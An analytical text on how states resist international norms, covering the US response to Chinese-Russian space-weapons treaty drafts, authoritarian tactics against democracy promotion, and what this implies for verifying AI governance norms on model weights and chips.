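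The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction anywhere in space and all weapons on the moon and other celestial bodies, but it does not forbid conventional weapons in orbit. This gap became a concern in 2001, when President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty limiting missile defences. China and Russia feared that American interceptors in orbit would one day stop their nuclear missiles and so undermine their deterrent. In 2002 they submitted a paper to the Conference on Disarmament proposing a ban on placing any weapons in space.

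The Bush administration denied that there was anything to discuss, and one American ambassador wrote that there was "simply no problem in outer space for arms control to solve". American diplomats also pressed the conference to accept a compromise programme that prioritised a treaty on nuclear bomb material and allowed discussion of space weapons but gave no mandate to negotiate on them. China and Russia accepted the compromise, expecting flexibility in return, and then wrote more detailed papers.

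In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 3,500 trackable pieces of debris. In February 2008 the United States shot down a failing spy satellite, explaining that its toxic fuel could endanger people on the ground. Bower and Lantis do not count the US strike as behavioural resistance, although many analysts saw it as a show of strength, because the US government never publicly connected it to its objections to arms control.

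A few weeks after the American shot, China and Russia presented a full draft treaty. Washington stopped denying the problem and attacked the solution:

- Nobody could define a space weapon, since so much space technology has both civilian and military uses.
- The draft was aimed at weapons placed in orbit and neglected those fired from the ground, like the missile China had just tested.
- It allowed states to research, build and store space weapons on Earth.
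- It did not explain how a ban on the use of force would fit with the right of self-defence.
- It had no binding verification, which the United States said was unrealistic in any case.

Not all of these objections were pretexts. The complaint about ground-based weapons was strong, because the draft would have restrained the interceptors that China and Russia feared while letting both countries develop the ground-based missiles that threatened American satellites. The complaint about verification is harder to take at face value, because the objector considered verification impossible, so no redraft could have met the objection.

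China and Russia answered the criticisms in writing and presented a revised draft in 2014. They acknowledged many of the American points and suggested settling them in negotiations. The United States rejected the new draft too and offered no wording of its own.

American policy changed a good deal between presidents, but the opposition to a binding treaty did not.

| President | View of the problem | Conduct on voluntary measures | Conduct on a binding treaty |
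|---|---|---|---|
| Bush | No arms race in space | Voted against a yearly UN resolution on them, 2005–08 | Rejected the 2008 draft |
| Obama | Space is "congested, contested, and competitive" | Abstained in 2009 and 2010, then voted in favour | Rejected the 2014 draft; allowed discussion but not negotiation |
| Trump (first term) | Space is "a warfighting domain" | Called them urgent, but voted against the resolution in 2018–20 because it linked them to a treaty | Blocked the final report of a UN expert group |
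| Biden (to 2022) | Criticised Chinese and Russian anti-satellite weapons | Announced a halt to destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles | Backed a UN working group on condition that it decided by consensus |

Bower and Lantis interpret growing support for voluntary measures as a defensive concession meant to draw attention away from the treaty. The United States gave up little when it halted missile tests in April 2022, as it had not carried out such a test since 2008. The Obama administration declined to join an EU-led voluntary code of conduct, which a senior American diplomat called "too restrictive".

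But this interpretation is difficult to disprove. Bower and Lantis write that the best evidence against it would be the United States proposing a norm that changed the status quo. The United States arguably did so in 2022, when it proposed a norm against tests that destroy satellites, but they classed that as defence of the status quo as well. Russia had destroyed a satellite in such a test five months earlier, so the norm addressed a real danger. A single promise that demands little of a state doesn't reveal its motive. Its later conduct is more informative, especially whether it builds on the concession or cites it as a reason to do nothing more.

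It is also uncertain how much the American resistance mattered. Any member could block the conference's work, as Pakistan did, so the draft treaty might have stalled even with American support. China and Russia could have taken it to a forum without a consensus rule, as the landmine campaigners did, but they wanted to keep their own vetoes.

In this dispute, two authoritarian governments proposed the new norm and won wide support in the Global South, while a democracy resisted it. Authoritarian governments use similar methods to resist democracy promotion. A country's form of government is therefore a poor guide to whether it will support or resist a given norm.

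### Disputes over application and disputes over validity

Some arguments are good for a norm. *Things we lost in the fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) distinguishes disputes over a norm's application from disputes over its validity. In the first kind, people accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular situation or what it requires there. In the second, they disagree about whether it should oblige anyone at all.

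Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think disputes over application are normal, because nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every case. They also think that settling these disputes makes the norm more precise. They suggest that an American breach of the ban on torture could strengthen the ban if the United States defended its conduct as a legitimate exception or other states condemned it, because either response would treat the ban as binding. Disputes over validity tend to weaken a norm, as breaches become common and other states eventually stop calling them breaches.

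They illustrate the two effects with R2P, where they see mostly disputes over application, and with the whaling ban, where opponents moved from disputing its application to disputing its validity. Bloomfield gives a whaling example of each kind of dispute. The ban exempts scientific research, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's whaling programme was not reasonable for its stated research aims. That dispute was about application, and the ruling set a useful precedent for the ban. The complaint that Westerners are "making dietary decisions for the rest of the world" is about validity, and no court could settle it.

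Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, extended the argument to six cases, adding the ban on torture, the duty to prosecute that the International Criminal Court embodies, and two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. They concluded that a norm stays robust under disputes over its application unless those disputes become permanent. In the modern cases, they attributed the shift from disputing a norm's application to attacking its validity to how fair states thought the procedures of international institutions were. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered. In one such shift, according to *Contestation from Within* (2024), African states' objections to the duty to prosecute grew more radical and spread until they challenged the wider system of international criminal accountability.

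If fairness matters this much, opponents can exploit the fact that so few people have a part in writing AI norms. A government that had no part in writing a rule on AI testing can easily move from arguing that the rule shouldn't apply to its small developers to complaining that nobody consulted it. Giving such governments a real say would not remove their objections, but it might keep the argument on how the rule should apply.

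R2P is a harder case to explain than Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's account implies. *Is the R2P Failing?* (2019) argues that disputes over how to apply R2P can strengthen it when states learn from them. But in 2011, after the Security Council had authorised the protection of civilians in Libya, NATO's intervention ended with the fall of the government, and more than a dozen states accused NATO of abusing R2P. Bloomfield thinks this is a large part of why no comparable intervention followed in Syria, where more than 200,000 people had died by the end of 2014. States can still accept a norm in principle while becoming much less willing to act on it.

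He also objects that the argument overlooks the difference between old and new norms. An established norm can survive when people decide it doesn't apply in a given case, but a new norm needs precedents, and it never acquires any if opponents find a reason why it doesn't fit each case that comes up.

This gives opponents a motive to disguise an attack on a norm's validity as a dispute about its application. In 2007 Western states wanted the Security Council to apply R2P to the conflict in Darfur, in western Sudan. China replied that there were still "differing understandings and interpretations" of the concept, and that the Council should leave further discussion to the General Assembly. The request for clarity was reasonable in itself, but China had long been sceptical of armed intervention under R2P, and an open-ended discussion in the Assembly, whose resolutions are only advisory, would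 have kept the Council from applying the norm. An AI developer could do the same by agreeing that new models need testing and then describing each release as an update to an old one.

Disguised resistance to a norm, however, creates a commitment that an open attack does not. A developer that says its latest release is too minor to need testing has conceded that a major one would need it, and critics can quote that concession when a major release arrives.

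### A short test for acts of resistance

Four questions are usually enough to classify an act of resistance:

1. Is the norm still a proposal, or do most of those it addresses already accept it? Open defence of the old rules against a proposal is antipreneurship. Resistance to an accepted norm is contestation, cheating or sabotage.
2. Does the actor admit what it is doing? If it hides a breach, it is probably cheating. If it is trying to make the norm unworkable for everyone, whether openly or not, it is committing sabotage.
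3. Is it relying on arguments, on the rules of a forum or on its own conduct? The answer may be more than one of these, and it indicates where supporters of the norm need to respond.
4. Can the actor name a case in which the norm would apply, or a version it would accept, and does it keep its word when that case or version comes along? If so, the dispute is about application or terms. If not, the actor is rejecting the norm itself, whatever words it uses.

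The American reply to the 2014 draft treaty consisted almost entirely of technical objections, but under the fourth question it counts as a rejection of binding limits on space weapons.

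## Democracy promotion and the methods used against it

Resistance to democracy as a norm usually comes from authoritarian governments, unlike resistance in the dispute over space weapons. Democracy promotion, meaning outside efforts to establish or strengthen democratic government in a country, became a regular part of Western foreign policy after the Cold War. The governments it threatens have had three decades to learn which defences work. Researchers have also had time to measure the results, which nobody can yet do for AI norms.

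Democracy promoters had most of the advantages in the 1990s, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had no rival. Gisselquist, Niño-Zarazúa and Samarin (2021), in *Does aid support democracy?*, cite estimates that 31% of the world's people lived in democracies in 1950 and 56% in 2000. By 2020 a majority (54%) again lived in autocracies, according to the V-Dem Institute, which scores countries on how democratic they are. Scholars disagree about how much foreign support contributed to the rise, and so about how much opposition to it contributed to the decline.

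### What promoters do

Promoters have five main instruments and often combine them:

- Democracy aid pays for work on elections, courts and the protection of human rights.
- Conditionality makes aid, trade or membership of an organisation depend on political reform.
- Election observers watch a campaign and a vote, then publish a verdict. The best-known observers in Europe and Central Asia work for the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), part of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).
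- Support for civil society goes to non-governmental organisations (NGOs), independent media and similar groups inside the country.
- Diplomatic pressure ranges from public criticism to sanctions. Japan, for example, has suggested that it would cut aid and investment if Thailand's military rulers did not hold elections, according to Youngs and Carothers (2026), in *Post-U.S. International Democracy Support*.

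Conditionality and sanctions change what rulers stand to gain or lose, while support for civil society strengthens people who already want reform. Corda and Cassani (2026), who study African countries that are becoming more autocratic, suggest that the two approaches could reinforce each other if sanctions reduce the ruling elite's revenue while aid helps its opponents. Both approaches depend on someone inside the country, either a ruler who wants what outsiders are offering or a local group that can use their help. Most methods of resistance work by making rulers want the offer less or by preventing local groups from using the help.

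### How well it works

The effect of democracy aid is hard to measure because donors choose where to send it. Aid will look more effective than it is if they favour countries that are already becoming more democratic, and less effective than it is if they favour the hardest cases.

In *Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building*, Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues (2018) updated their earlier study of spending by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the main American aid agency, from 1990 to 2003. In that earlier work, they gave each country its own starting level of democracy and yearly trend. They then tested whether a country scored above its trend when USAID spent more on democracy there, after allowing for economic growth, political violence, democracy in nearby countries and other influences.

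Ten million dollars of American democracy aid was associated with a rise of about a quarter of a point on a 13-point scale built from ratings by Freedom House, an American organisation. That is a small change, but the average country was gaining only 0.04 points a year. The average country also received much less than $10 million. It received $2.3 million a year, which on the same estimate would add 0.06 points. Other kinds of American aid had no measurable effect on democracy.

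To address the problem of donors' choices, the team pointed out that Egypt regularly received $30–50 million a year in democracy aid with a score of around 3, and that USAID often ended its assistance to countries that had become democratic, such as Poland and Botswana. They also looked for factors that would affect how much aid a country received without directly affecting its democracy, such as how often the *New York Times* mentioned the secretary of state, or an assistant secretary, in connection with the country. When the team used these factors to isolate the effect of aid, their estimate fell by about a fifth. The method assumes that attention from senior American diplomats has no effect of its own on a country's politics, which is debatable because such attention often comes with pressure.

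In one unfavorable result, American aid for human rights was associated with more reports of human-rights violations, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt research finds US assistance for democracy building works* (2005). Better reporting may explain this, since groups with money to investigate abuses will probably find more of them.

The update covered 145 countries and used V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 100. It found a much weaker effect after 2000.

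| Period | Measure of democracy | Rise for each $10 million | Share of the whole scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2003 | Freedom House, 1 to 13 | 0.26 points | 2.2% |
| 1992–2000 | V-Dem, 0 to 100 | about 7 points | 7% |
| 2001–14 | V-Dem, 0 to 100 | about 0.3 points | 0.3% |

This collapse began in about 2001, before most of the laws and organisations described below existed, so the opponents of democracy promotion may not have caused it. One set of spending records also replaces another at that point, and Finkel and colleagues warn that the change of data may account for part of the difference. Even the weak later effect was about two and a half times the average country's yearly change, because most countries changed very little.

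In the later period, aid worked better in countries that were neither very democratic nor very autocratic, and worse in those where democracy was already declining. It also worked better when donors kept spending steady and concentrated it on one or two kinds of programme. The effect of extra money approached zero once the United States was spending $200–300 million a year in a country. Results were also weaker where American security assistance was high. *Effects of US Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2014*, by Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues, interprets this as a sign of competing priorities.

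Other research mostly agrees that democracy aid does some good. Gisselquist and colleagues reviewed the quantitative literature up to 2020, about 90 studies, and concluded that it generally helps, and helps more than ordinary development aid. They think this is because democracy aid goes directly to the institutions and people who can bring about change. They also found that its success depends on politics inside the recipient country.

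EU membership is a much bigger incentive than any grant. A country that wants to join must first meet political conditions known as the Copenhagen criteria. Cooley (2015), in *Countering Democratic Norms*, notes that these gave democrats in Slovakia and Romania a standard by which to criticise their own governments. Kelemen and Knutsen (2026), in *Democracy Aid*, cite recent research which found that EU democracy promotion in Eastern Europe was most effective when linked to accession talks or easier visas. They also cite a study of EU democracy assistance to 126 countries, which found positive effects and attributed them to the conditions and monitoring attached to the money. Kelemen and Knutsen argue for more democracy aid but acknowledge that many studies find it works only in some circumstances.

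The offer of EU membership has limits. Most countries cannot join, and those that have joined no longer need to earn admission. Hungary was already a member when its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, openly questioned whether liberal democracies could stay competitive. A ruler who expects to lose a fair election also has little reason to accept the conditions, however generous the reward.

### Cutting off local partners

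Whitehead's *Anti-Democracy Promotion* lists four reasons governments resist democracy promotion: survival in power, alliances, calculations about domestic politics, and principle, usually the defence of national sovereignty. He also notes that some of the governments trying out counter-strategies are unorthodox democracies. For a government worried about its survival, the biggest threat is domestic critics with foreign allies.

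In the 1990s, the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described a "boomerang" pattern, in which local groups that cannot persuade their own government get foreign NGOs, international organisations and sympathetic states to pressure it. Cooley thinks such accounts were too optimistic because they assumed governments would leave the local groups alone.

Many governments stopped doing so after the "colour revolutions", in which protests over flawed elections brought down the rulers of Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. Experts still dispute how much Western-funded NGOs contributed to these revolutions, but within eighteen months of the one in Kyrgyzstan, all five former Soviet republics in Central Asia had passed restrictive laws on registering NGOs.

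The restrictions spread far beyond the region. Cooley cites a 2013 study of 98 countries in which 12 governments prohibited foreign funding of NGOs and another 38 restricted it, 20 of them since 2002. Another survey found that 45 countries had passed laws restricting such funding since 1993, 38 of them since 2003. Governments seem to have copied the restrictions from their neighbours, which is also how many of the norms they were meant to stop had spread. India, Mexico and Canada also made it harder for foreign-funded groups to operate, which shows that the idea appeals to elected governments too.

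A 2012 Russian law required NGOs that received foreign money to register as "foreign agents" or pay fines. Few registered, so the authorities changed the law to let the justice ministry decide which groups to label. By 2015 the ministry had warned twenty groups, and at least six, including election watchdogs and gay-rights organisations, had closed rather than accept the label.

Ethiopia's 2009 law had a larger effect. Researchers found that 90% of the domestic NGOs working on political or human-rights issues either closed or moved into less contentious work, such as economic development and social services. The groups that moved may have suited the government better than those that closed, because NGOs often pay for health and aid programmes that the government would otherwise have to provide or do without. One advantage of a funding law over a violent crackdown is that it can reduce criticism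 while preserving these services.

Governments justify foreign-agent laws by saying that foreigners should not pay for domestic politics. This concern is reasonable, and many democracies ban foreign donations to political parties. But requiring every group to publish its foreign income would largely address it. Russia's law went further by attaching a label that suggests a group is spying, and by letting officials choose which groups receive it.

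### Imitating civil society and election observers

A government that has silenced its critics may still want the approval that independent groups can give. Some governments have therefore created organisations that look like NGOs but depend on the state, and have funded patriotic youth movements such as Russia's Nashi.

By the 2000s, most governments felt obliged to invite election observers because refusing would suggest they had something to hide. This made election observation an attractive target for imitation. Some governments invite what Cooley calls "zombie" monitors, who look independent but are there to approve a flawed election. These governments formally accept the norm of outside observation but make sure that most of the observers are friendly.

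Azerbaijan's presidential election of October 2013 is his main example. Forty-two organisations observed it, many of them previously unknown. The election commission accidentally published a result before voting had started, showing President Ilham Aliyev with nearly 73%. He later won with almost 85%. Of the observer groups that reported on the election, only ODIHR was critical.

Few people abroad probably believed the other reports, but Cooley argues that the reports didn't need to convince them. Zombie monitors confuse the public about what happened, give state media something favourable to quote, and make the government's claims that its critics are biased more plausible. When one group out of dozens objects, the government can easily present that group as the outlier. This method exploits the fact that people who can't check evidence for themselves tend to count opinions without asking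 how each observer reached theirs.

Regional organisations can supply many observers who are friendly to the host government. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, has sent its own observers since 2005. By 2015 they had contradicted ODIHR in every election in the region that both had observed, except the 2010 vote that made Viktor Yanukovych president of Ukraine. The South American body UNASUR wanted its monitors to "accompany" the host government through the election and did not expect them to judge the campaign or the vote. Cooley sees this as an attempt to change the purpose of observation from assessing an election on behalf of voters to helping the government run it.

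Such copies are harder to answer than an open refusal because critics must first explain why they aren't genuine. Cooley recommends measuring all observers against published standards. Election observation already has a code that covers topics such as long-term monitoring. Any norm that relies on outside inspection needs a similar definition of a competent and independent inspector before governments start supplying their own inspectors.

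### Finding other patrons

Conditionality works only if the ruler cannot get the same benefits elsewhere. China has offered loans with fewer political conditions than Western donors require, often secured by access to oil, minerals or other assets. Cooley reports that China lent about $10 billion for development in Africa from 2009 to 2012 and about twice that from January 2013 to February 2015. In the four years before he wrote, China had lent more in Latin America than the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank combined.

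A government can improve its bargaining position by having other partners it could turn to, even if it never does. Donors who fear losing influence may then ask less of it. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, for example, repeatedly raised the idea of dropping EU membership talks and joining the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security group that includes China and Russia.

Some rulers have avoided specific demands by turning to other patrons. Sri Lanka's government sought reconstruction money from China and India in 2009, after Western donors raised human-rights objections to its brutal final offensive against Tamil rebels. Saudi money helped Egypt's elites avoid American and European conditions. In Ukraine, the EU wanted Yanukovych to free the opposition leader Yulia Tymoshenko, pass an anti-corruption law and reform elections before it would sign an association agreement.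 Russia's offer of economic support, including cheap gas, enabled him to turn the EU down. Protesters brought down his government soon afterwards.

The new patrons' influence is easy to overstate. Ethiopia's government refused to democratise even though China, which had become as important an economic partner as the West, could not have replaced European and American aid and trade. Angola had so much oil that it depended little on Western donors. In both countries, Western pressure would probably have failed even without China. A patron makes the most difference when a ruler badly needs outside money and could survive the reforms that Western donors demand, because without the patron he might have accepted them.

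New lending institutions make the choice more permanent. In 2014 China backed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and the United States lobbied its allies not to join. By 2015, 53 states had joined, including France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia. Their membership may have given them some say over how the bank lends, but it also made the bank more respectable.

### Protective regional organisations

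After the Cold War, scholars expected regional organisations to help democracy, largely because the EU had done so. Groups with authoritarian members have often protected those members' governments instead. China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) in 2001 on what its members call the "Shanghai Spirit": respect for sovereignty, no interference in each other's affairs and no political conditions on aid. Like the Southeast Asian governments that Acharya studied, they made non-interference a principle of membership, so each can describe outside criticism as an offence against the whole group.

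Some regional security agreements make neighbouring countries risky for dissidents in exile. Under the SCO's 2009 anti-terrorism treaty, members share a blacklist of suspected terrorists and "extremists". A member can hand over a suspect to another based on an accusation, with no clear standard of evidence, and security services may investigate on each other's territory. The six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council signed a similar pact in 2012. Kuwait's parliament delayed ratification because members feared that the pact would undermine the constitution. Soon after Kuwait ratified it in 2015, the authorities reportedly detained three prominent activists at Saudi Arabia's request.

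Opponents have also worked inside older organisations. The OSCE had long promoted democratic principles in the former Soviet republics, but Cooley cites research showing that it weakened its projects in Central Asia as the SCO's principles became more influential there. A group of states led by Russia has proposed reducing ODIHR's budget and autonomy. This would weaken the one observer mission that had criticised Azerbaijan's election, without the states having to dispute its findings.

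Elected governments sometimes help shield their neighbours from criticism. Cooley thinks Brazil and South Africa avoided criticising others in their regions because they wanted recognition as regional leaders and feared resentment. But regional organisations can also support democratic norms. The African Union refuses to recognise governments that take power in a coup, although it also declared the Democratic Republic of Congo's chaotic 2011 election a success. Several organisations with mostly authoritarian members have written democracy, human rights and the rule of law into their texts. They may have done so to attract aid and forestall outside pressure, but citizens of the member states can then cite these commitments.

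### Rival principles

Openly defending dictatorship wins few allies, so opponents of democracy promotion usually appeal to a counter-norm, a rival principle that gives governments a respectable reason to resist pressure to democratise. Cooley describes counter-norms based on security, civilisational diversity and traditional values.

He considers security the most powerful. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council required every state to criminalise financing terrorism and authorised governments to draw up their own blacklists. It set no clear criteria for listing people and no procedure for removing them, so governments could add their political opponents. States also had a reason to accept each other's lists, since each wanted the others to accept its own. The number of "red notices", by which the police organisation Interpol asks states to find and arrest someone, rose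 from 1,277 in 2002 to 8,132 a decade later. A legal watchdog attributed much of the increase to Russia, Iran, Turkey, Belarus and a few other governments.

Democracies had already accepted that the threat of terrorism justified giving up some liberty, so authoritarian governments did not have to invent this counter-norm. Democracy promoters could hardly reject the principle, so they could only argue case by case about whether it applied, against governments that controlled most of the evidence.

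China is the leading advocate of civilisational diversity, the idea that no political system suits every culture and that outsiders should not impose theirs. This appeals to many formerly colonised countries, and it is partly right, since democracies differ widely in their institutions. But the argument is weak where the government claims to speak for the civilisation. Citizens in very different regions, including those living under autocracies, have similar ideas about the value of democracy and what makes an election free and fair.

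Russia has promoted traditional values, arguing that Western individualism has led to moral decay. In September 2012 it co-sponsored a resolution in the UN Human Rights Council calling for more appreciation of such values in human-rights work. The resolution passed by 25 votes to 15, with seven abstentions. The EU objected that traditional values are "inherently subjective" and could undermine the universality of rights. In October 2014 Kyrgyzstan's parliament, one of the more pluralistic in Central Asia, overwhelmingly approved a bill against "propaganda" for gay relationships. Bills like this divide the people whom democracy promoters hope to unite, because many citizens who want fair elections also hold conservative views about sex.

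All three counter-norms allow a government to say it respects human rights in general while refusing to let outsiders decide what those rights require. They also suit different audiences, so a government can cite terrorism to Western diplomats, sovereignty to its neighbours and tradition to its voters.

### Do autocracies promote autocracy?

Russia, China and Saudi Arabia all suppress demands for democracy at home, but scholars who compared their foreign policies found little evidence that they try to install their own system of government, or any other kind of autocracy, abroad. The three states resisted Western democracy promotion when it threatened their security, their economic interests or their hold on power. This behaviour is less coherent than the organised campaign against democracy that Cooley's account could suggest.

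China paid little attention to European and American efforts to promote democracy in Angola, Ethiopia and Myanmar, which posed no threat to it. It took a much harder line in Hong Kong, where a successful democracy could have become an example for people on the mainland. Saudi Arabia helped Bahrain's monarchy put down protests in 2011 because it feared they would spread. It also opposed the Muslim Brotherhood in Egypt, because an elected Islamist government challenged its own claim to be the protector of Islam. Russia welcomed the Kyrgyz revolution of 2005 as an opportunity to increase its influence in Central Asia, although other governments in the region saw it as a warning.

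Resistance can also backfire. Russia used trade restrictions and support for separatists against Ukraine, Georgia and Moldova, and the pressure strengthened pro-EU politicians there. All three countries signed association agreements with the EU. Armenia depended on the Russian market about as much as they did, but it had a more pressing security problem and joined Russia's customs union instead. The same method had different results because the countries' domestic politics and security needs differed.

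These scholars conclude that conditions inside the target country matter more than anything other autocracies do. Outsiders on either side can strengthen existing groups but can rarely create them. Western governments have also often put stability before democracy, as when they tolerated the crackdown in Bahrain, so some of their failures can be explained without foreign sabotage.

This is a useful correction to talk of an authoritarian bloc, but it is only partly reassuring, because an NGO law, a friendly observer mission or an unconditional loan can help an autocrat survive whatever the motives of the government that inspired or supplied it. Rulers also learn from each other without coordinating. Motives do matter for what democracy promoters should do next. A government that resists because it fears for its security may accept a reform that leaves its alliances alone, while one that fears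 losing an election will not.

### When the main promoter withdraws

In 2025, US cuts to foreign aid helped the opponents of democracy promotion more than any of these methods had. According to the Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025), the Trump administration concluded its review of foreign aid in March by terminating 86% of USAID's awards and 41% of the State Department's, worth about $80.5 billion. Programmes for democracy, human rights, governance and peacebuilding lost 97% of their projects. USAID has since closed.

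The United States used to lead democracy promotion and still supports some of it. Congress has kept funding the National Endowment for Democracy, and the State Department still has some money for democracy aid. But Youngs and Carothers also report that the administration has actively supported illiberal parties and politicians in parts of Europe and Latin America.

Carothers, Kleinfeld and Youngs (2025), in *What Future for International Democracy Support?*, thought that the shock could become an opportunity to rebuild democracy support in a different form. A year later, Youngs and Carothers found many meetings and declarations but no replacement for the United States. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden had all cut democracy aid. The United Kingdom was reducing its aid budget to 0.3% of GDP and had cut democracy aid disproportionately. The European Commission had offered money to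 some groups that lost American grants, but also proposed ending the EU's separate budget for democracy and human rights. Governments in the Global South spoke up for democratic values but had done little of significance to promote them abroad.

Several writers expect repression to increase as a result. Matthew Cebul and Sharan Grewal argue that the abrupt end of American support has already contributed to it in countries including Georgia, Hungary and Turkey, and Brian Klaas writes that despots can now relax. A 2021 study by Hernandez and Scott, which Kelemen and Knutsen cite, gives them some support. It found that governments became more repressive after sudden reductions in democracy aid to civil society. The 2025 cuts were larger and more sudden than almost any that such a study could have covered.

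Other political scientists expect many liberal practices to survive in autocracies, because rulers have found their own uses for them. Elections show a ruler where he is unpopular and which local politicians are worth winning over. Seats for women in parliament can bring him new supporters, and an anti-corruption drive can make him popular. Many governments adopted these practices only to satisfy foreign donors, but kept them because ruling by force alone is expensive and a large security service can become a threat to the ruler who built it.

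Citizens also come to expect what they have been promised. Once a country has held multiparty elections for years, abolishing them is an obvious provocation, and security forces may refuse to fire on the crowds that protest. Activists can cite treaty standards and complain to courts and human-rights commissions, and governments rarely leave the international organisations they have joined. The argument resembles Robert Keohane's claim that world trade institutions can outlast the dominant power that helped create them.

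Some evidence supports this view. V-Dem's scores for political killings and torture in autocracies remained fairly stable up to 2024. In closed autocracies, which hold no competitive elections, the scores had recently worsened but were still better than their 1980s average. Voters in Zambia, Guatemala and Honduras have removed increasingly repressive rulers. The Philippine government handed former president Rodrigo Duterte to the International Criminal Court in March 2025. Malaysia's opposition parties won in 2018 after competing in unfair elections for decades.

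Nearly all of this evidence comes from before the American withdrawal, so it cannot show what happens without American support. The argument also depends on nobody replacing that support with an organised effort to spread other norms. And a practice can survive in a form that no longer limits anyone. A ruler who keeps elections because they help him stay in power will also keep the zombie monitors and the NGO law that make them safe for him. The scholars who expect these practices to persist accept much of this. They think multiparty elections and women's rights are the most likely to last, because autocrats can tolerate them, and they compare today's autocracies with those of the Cold War rather than with democracies.

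Rulers may also lose interest in liberal practices when they feel seriously threatened. Russia became less free from the 1990s onwards, but for more than two decades it kept somewhat competitive elections and some independent media. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government made it a crime to "discredit" the army, shut down almost all the remaining independent media and detained thousands of protesters.

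## How influencing a technology differs from influencing a regime

A ruler who holds a fair election may lose office, and sometimes his fortune or freedom, while a developer that tests a model before release usually loses some time and money. The methods rulers use against democracy promotion reflect how much they have to lose, so the same methods may work differently when outsiders want to change how people build or use a technology.

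| | Changing a regime | Changing a technology or its use |
|---|---|---|
| Who must change their conduct | A ruler, and the officials and soldiers who keep him in power | Developers, their suppliers and their customers, including armies and police |
| What they lose by complying | Possibly office, wealth or liberty | Usually time, money or an advantage over rivals |
| Whether outsiders can observe compliance | Partly, since elections and arrests have witnesses | They can see a data centre but not what runs in it |
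| How fast the target changes | Usually over years, apart from coups and revolutions | Over months |
| Whether it can cross borders as a copy | Laws can, but working institutions rarely do | A trained model can, complete and at almost no cost |
| Whether the change is reversible | Yes, though citizens may resist | A developer can drop a safeguard quietly, but nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded |
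| Outside leverage | Aid, membership, sanctions, help for local groups | Scarce inputs, access to markets, mutual limits |

The most important difference is what a ruler and a developer each lose by following shared norms, because this determines what outsiders can offer them. A ruler who would lose a free election gains nothing if his neighbours hold free elections too, and their example may encourage his critics. A developer that spends three months on testing loses much less if its competitors must do the same. A believable promise that everyone will comply is therefore valuable to a developer but nearly worthless to a ruler. Arms control depends on such promises. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that no outside authority can force states to keep an agreement, so states generally rely on reciprocity, each complying as long as the other does.

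There are exceptions. A start-up with one product may not survive a long delay. An army that gives up a decisive weapon may lose a war, and a ruler can be removed by a lost war just as by a lost election. A popular autocrat might risk little by holding a fair vote.

Rapid change makes a technology hard to govern. A programme that raises a country's democracy score by a fraction of a point a year can still succeed, because the country's courts and parties will be much the same next year. But an AI rule that takes ten years to negotiate may apply to systems that nobody uses any more.

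### Detection and disclosure

Parties to an agreement need enough information to detect cheating, but the same information can help a rival. Political scientists who studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons, argue that two features of a technology determine how serious this problem is.

The first is distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the military and civilian versions look like, whether they are made in the same way, where and how they are deployed, and how quickly one could be converted into the other. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology will learn about much more than the agreement covers.

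The parties need closer inspection when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, but that inspection reveals too much when the technology is used throughout the economy. Arms control is hardest when both conditions hold, a combination these scholars call the "dead zone".

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Few obstacles (long-range missiles since the 1970s) | States rely on their own intelligence or accept limited inspections (warships) |
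| Hard to tell apart | States can accept intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | Dead zone (drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970) |

Some technologies have moved from one category to another, which makes the argument easier to test. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and were launched from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

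A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s both armies and businesses depended on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. At one point the Soviets asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States later objected that nobody could verify a ban on space weapons. This objection therefore had a technical basis, even if it was also a convenient reason to refuse.

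Only five of the 29 cases in the study fall in the dead zone, and politics contributed to some of the failures, so the evidence is only suggestive. Biotechnology, one of the five, did produce the Biological Weapons Convention, but that treaty has serious verification problems. The scholars expect military AI to fall in the dead zone as well, and consider the obstacles insurmountable. They suggest that states regulate how others use such technologies instead of which ones they possess, although a state can then respond only after the damage is done.

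### Model weights, chips and data centres

"AI" is too broad a category for this test, because the things a developer needs differ greatly in how easily outsiders can see them. The study's two questions are still the right ones to ask, but it left out means of production and components such as microprocessors, so applying it to chips and data centres goes beyond its evidence.

Model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, are deep in the dead zone. The same file can help a hospital write software or help an army find flaws in an enemy's software. Switching between these uses may take only new instructions. The owner can hardly let a rival's inspectors examine the file freely, because anyone who copies it has the product.

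Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. An inspector can tell an advanced AI chip from an ordinary one, but can't tell whether it will be used to train AI for a weapon or a translation tool. A norm that limits how many advanced chips a country or company may have is therefore much easier to verify than one that limits how they use them. Counting chips also reveals little about the owner's software. The main difficulty is finding hidden chips.

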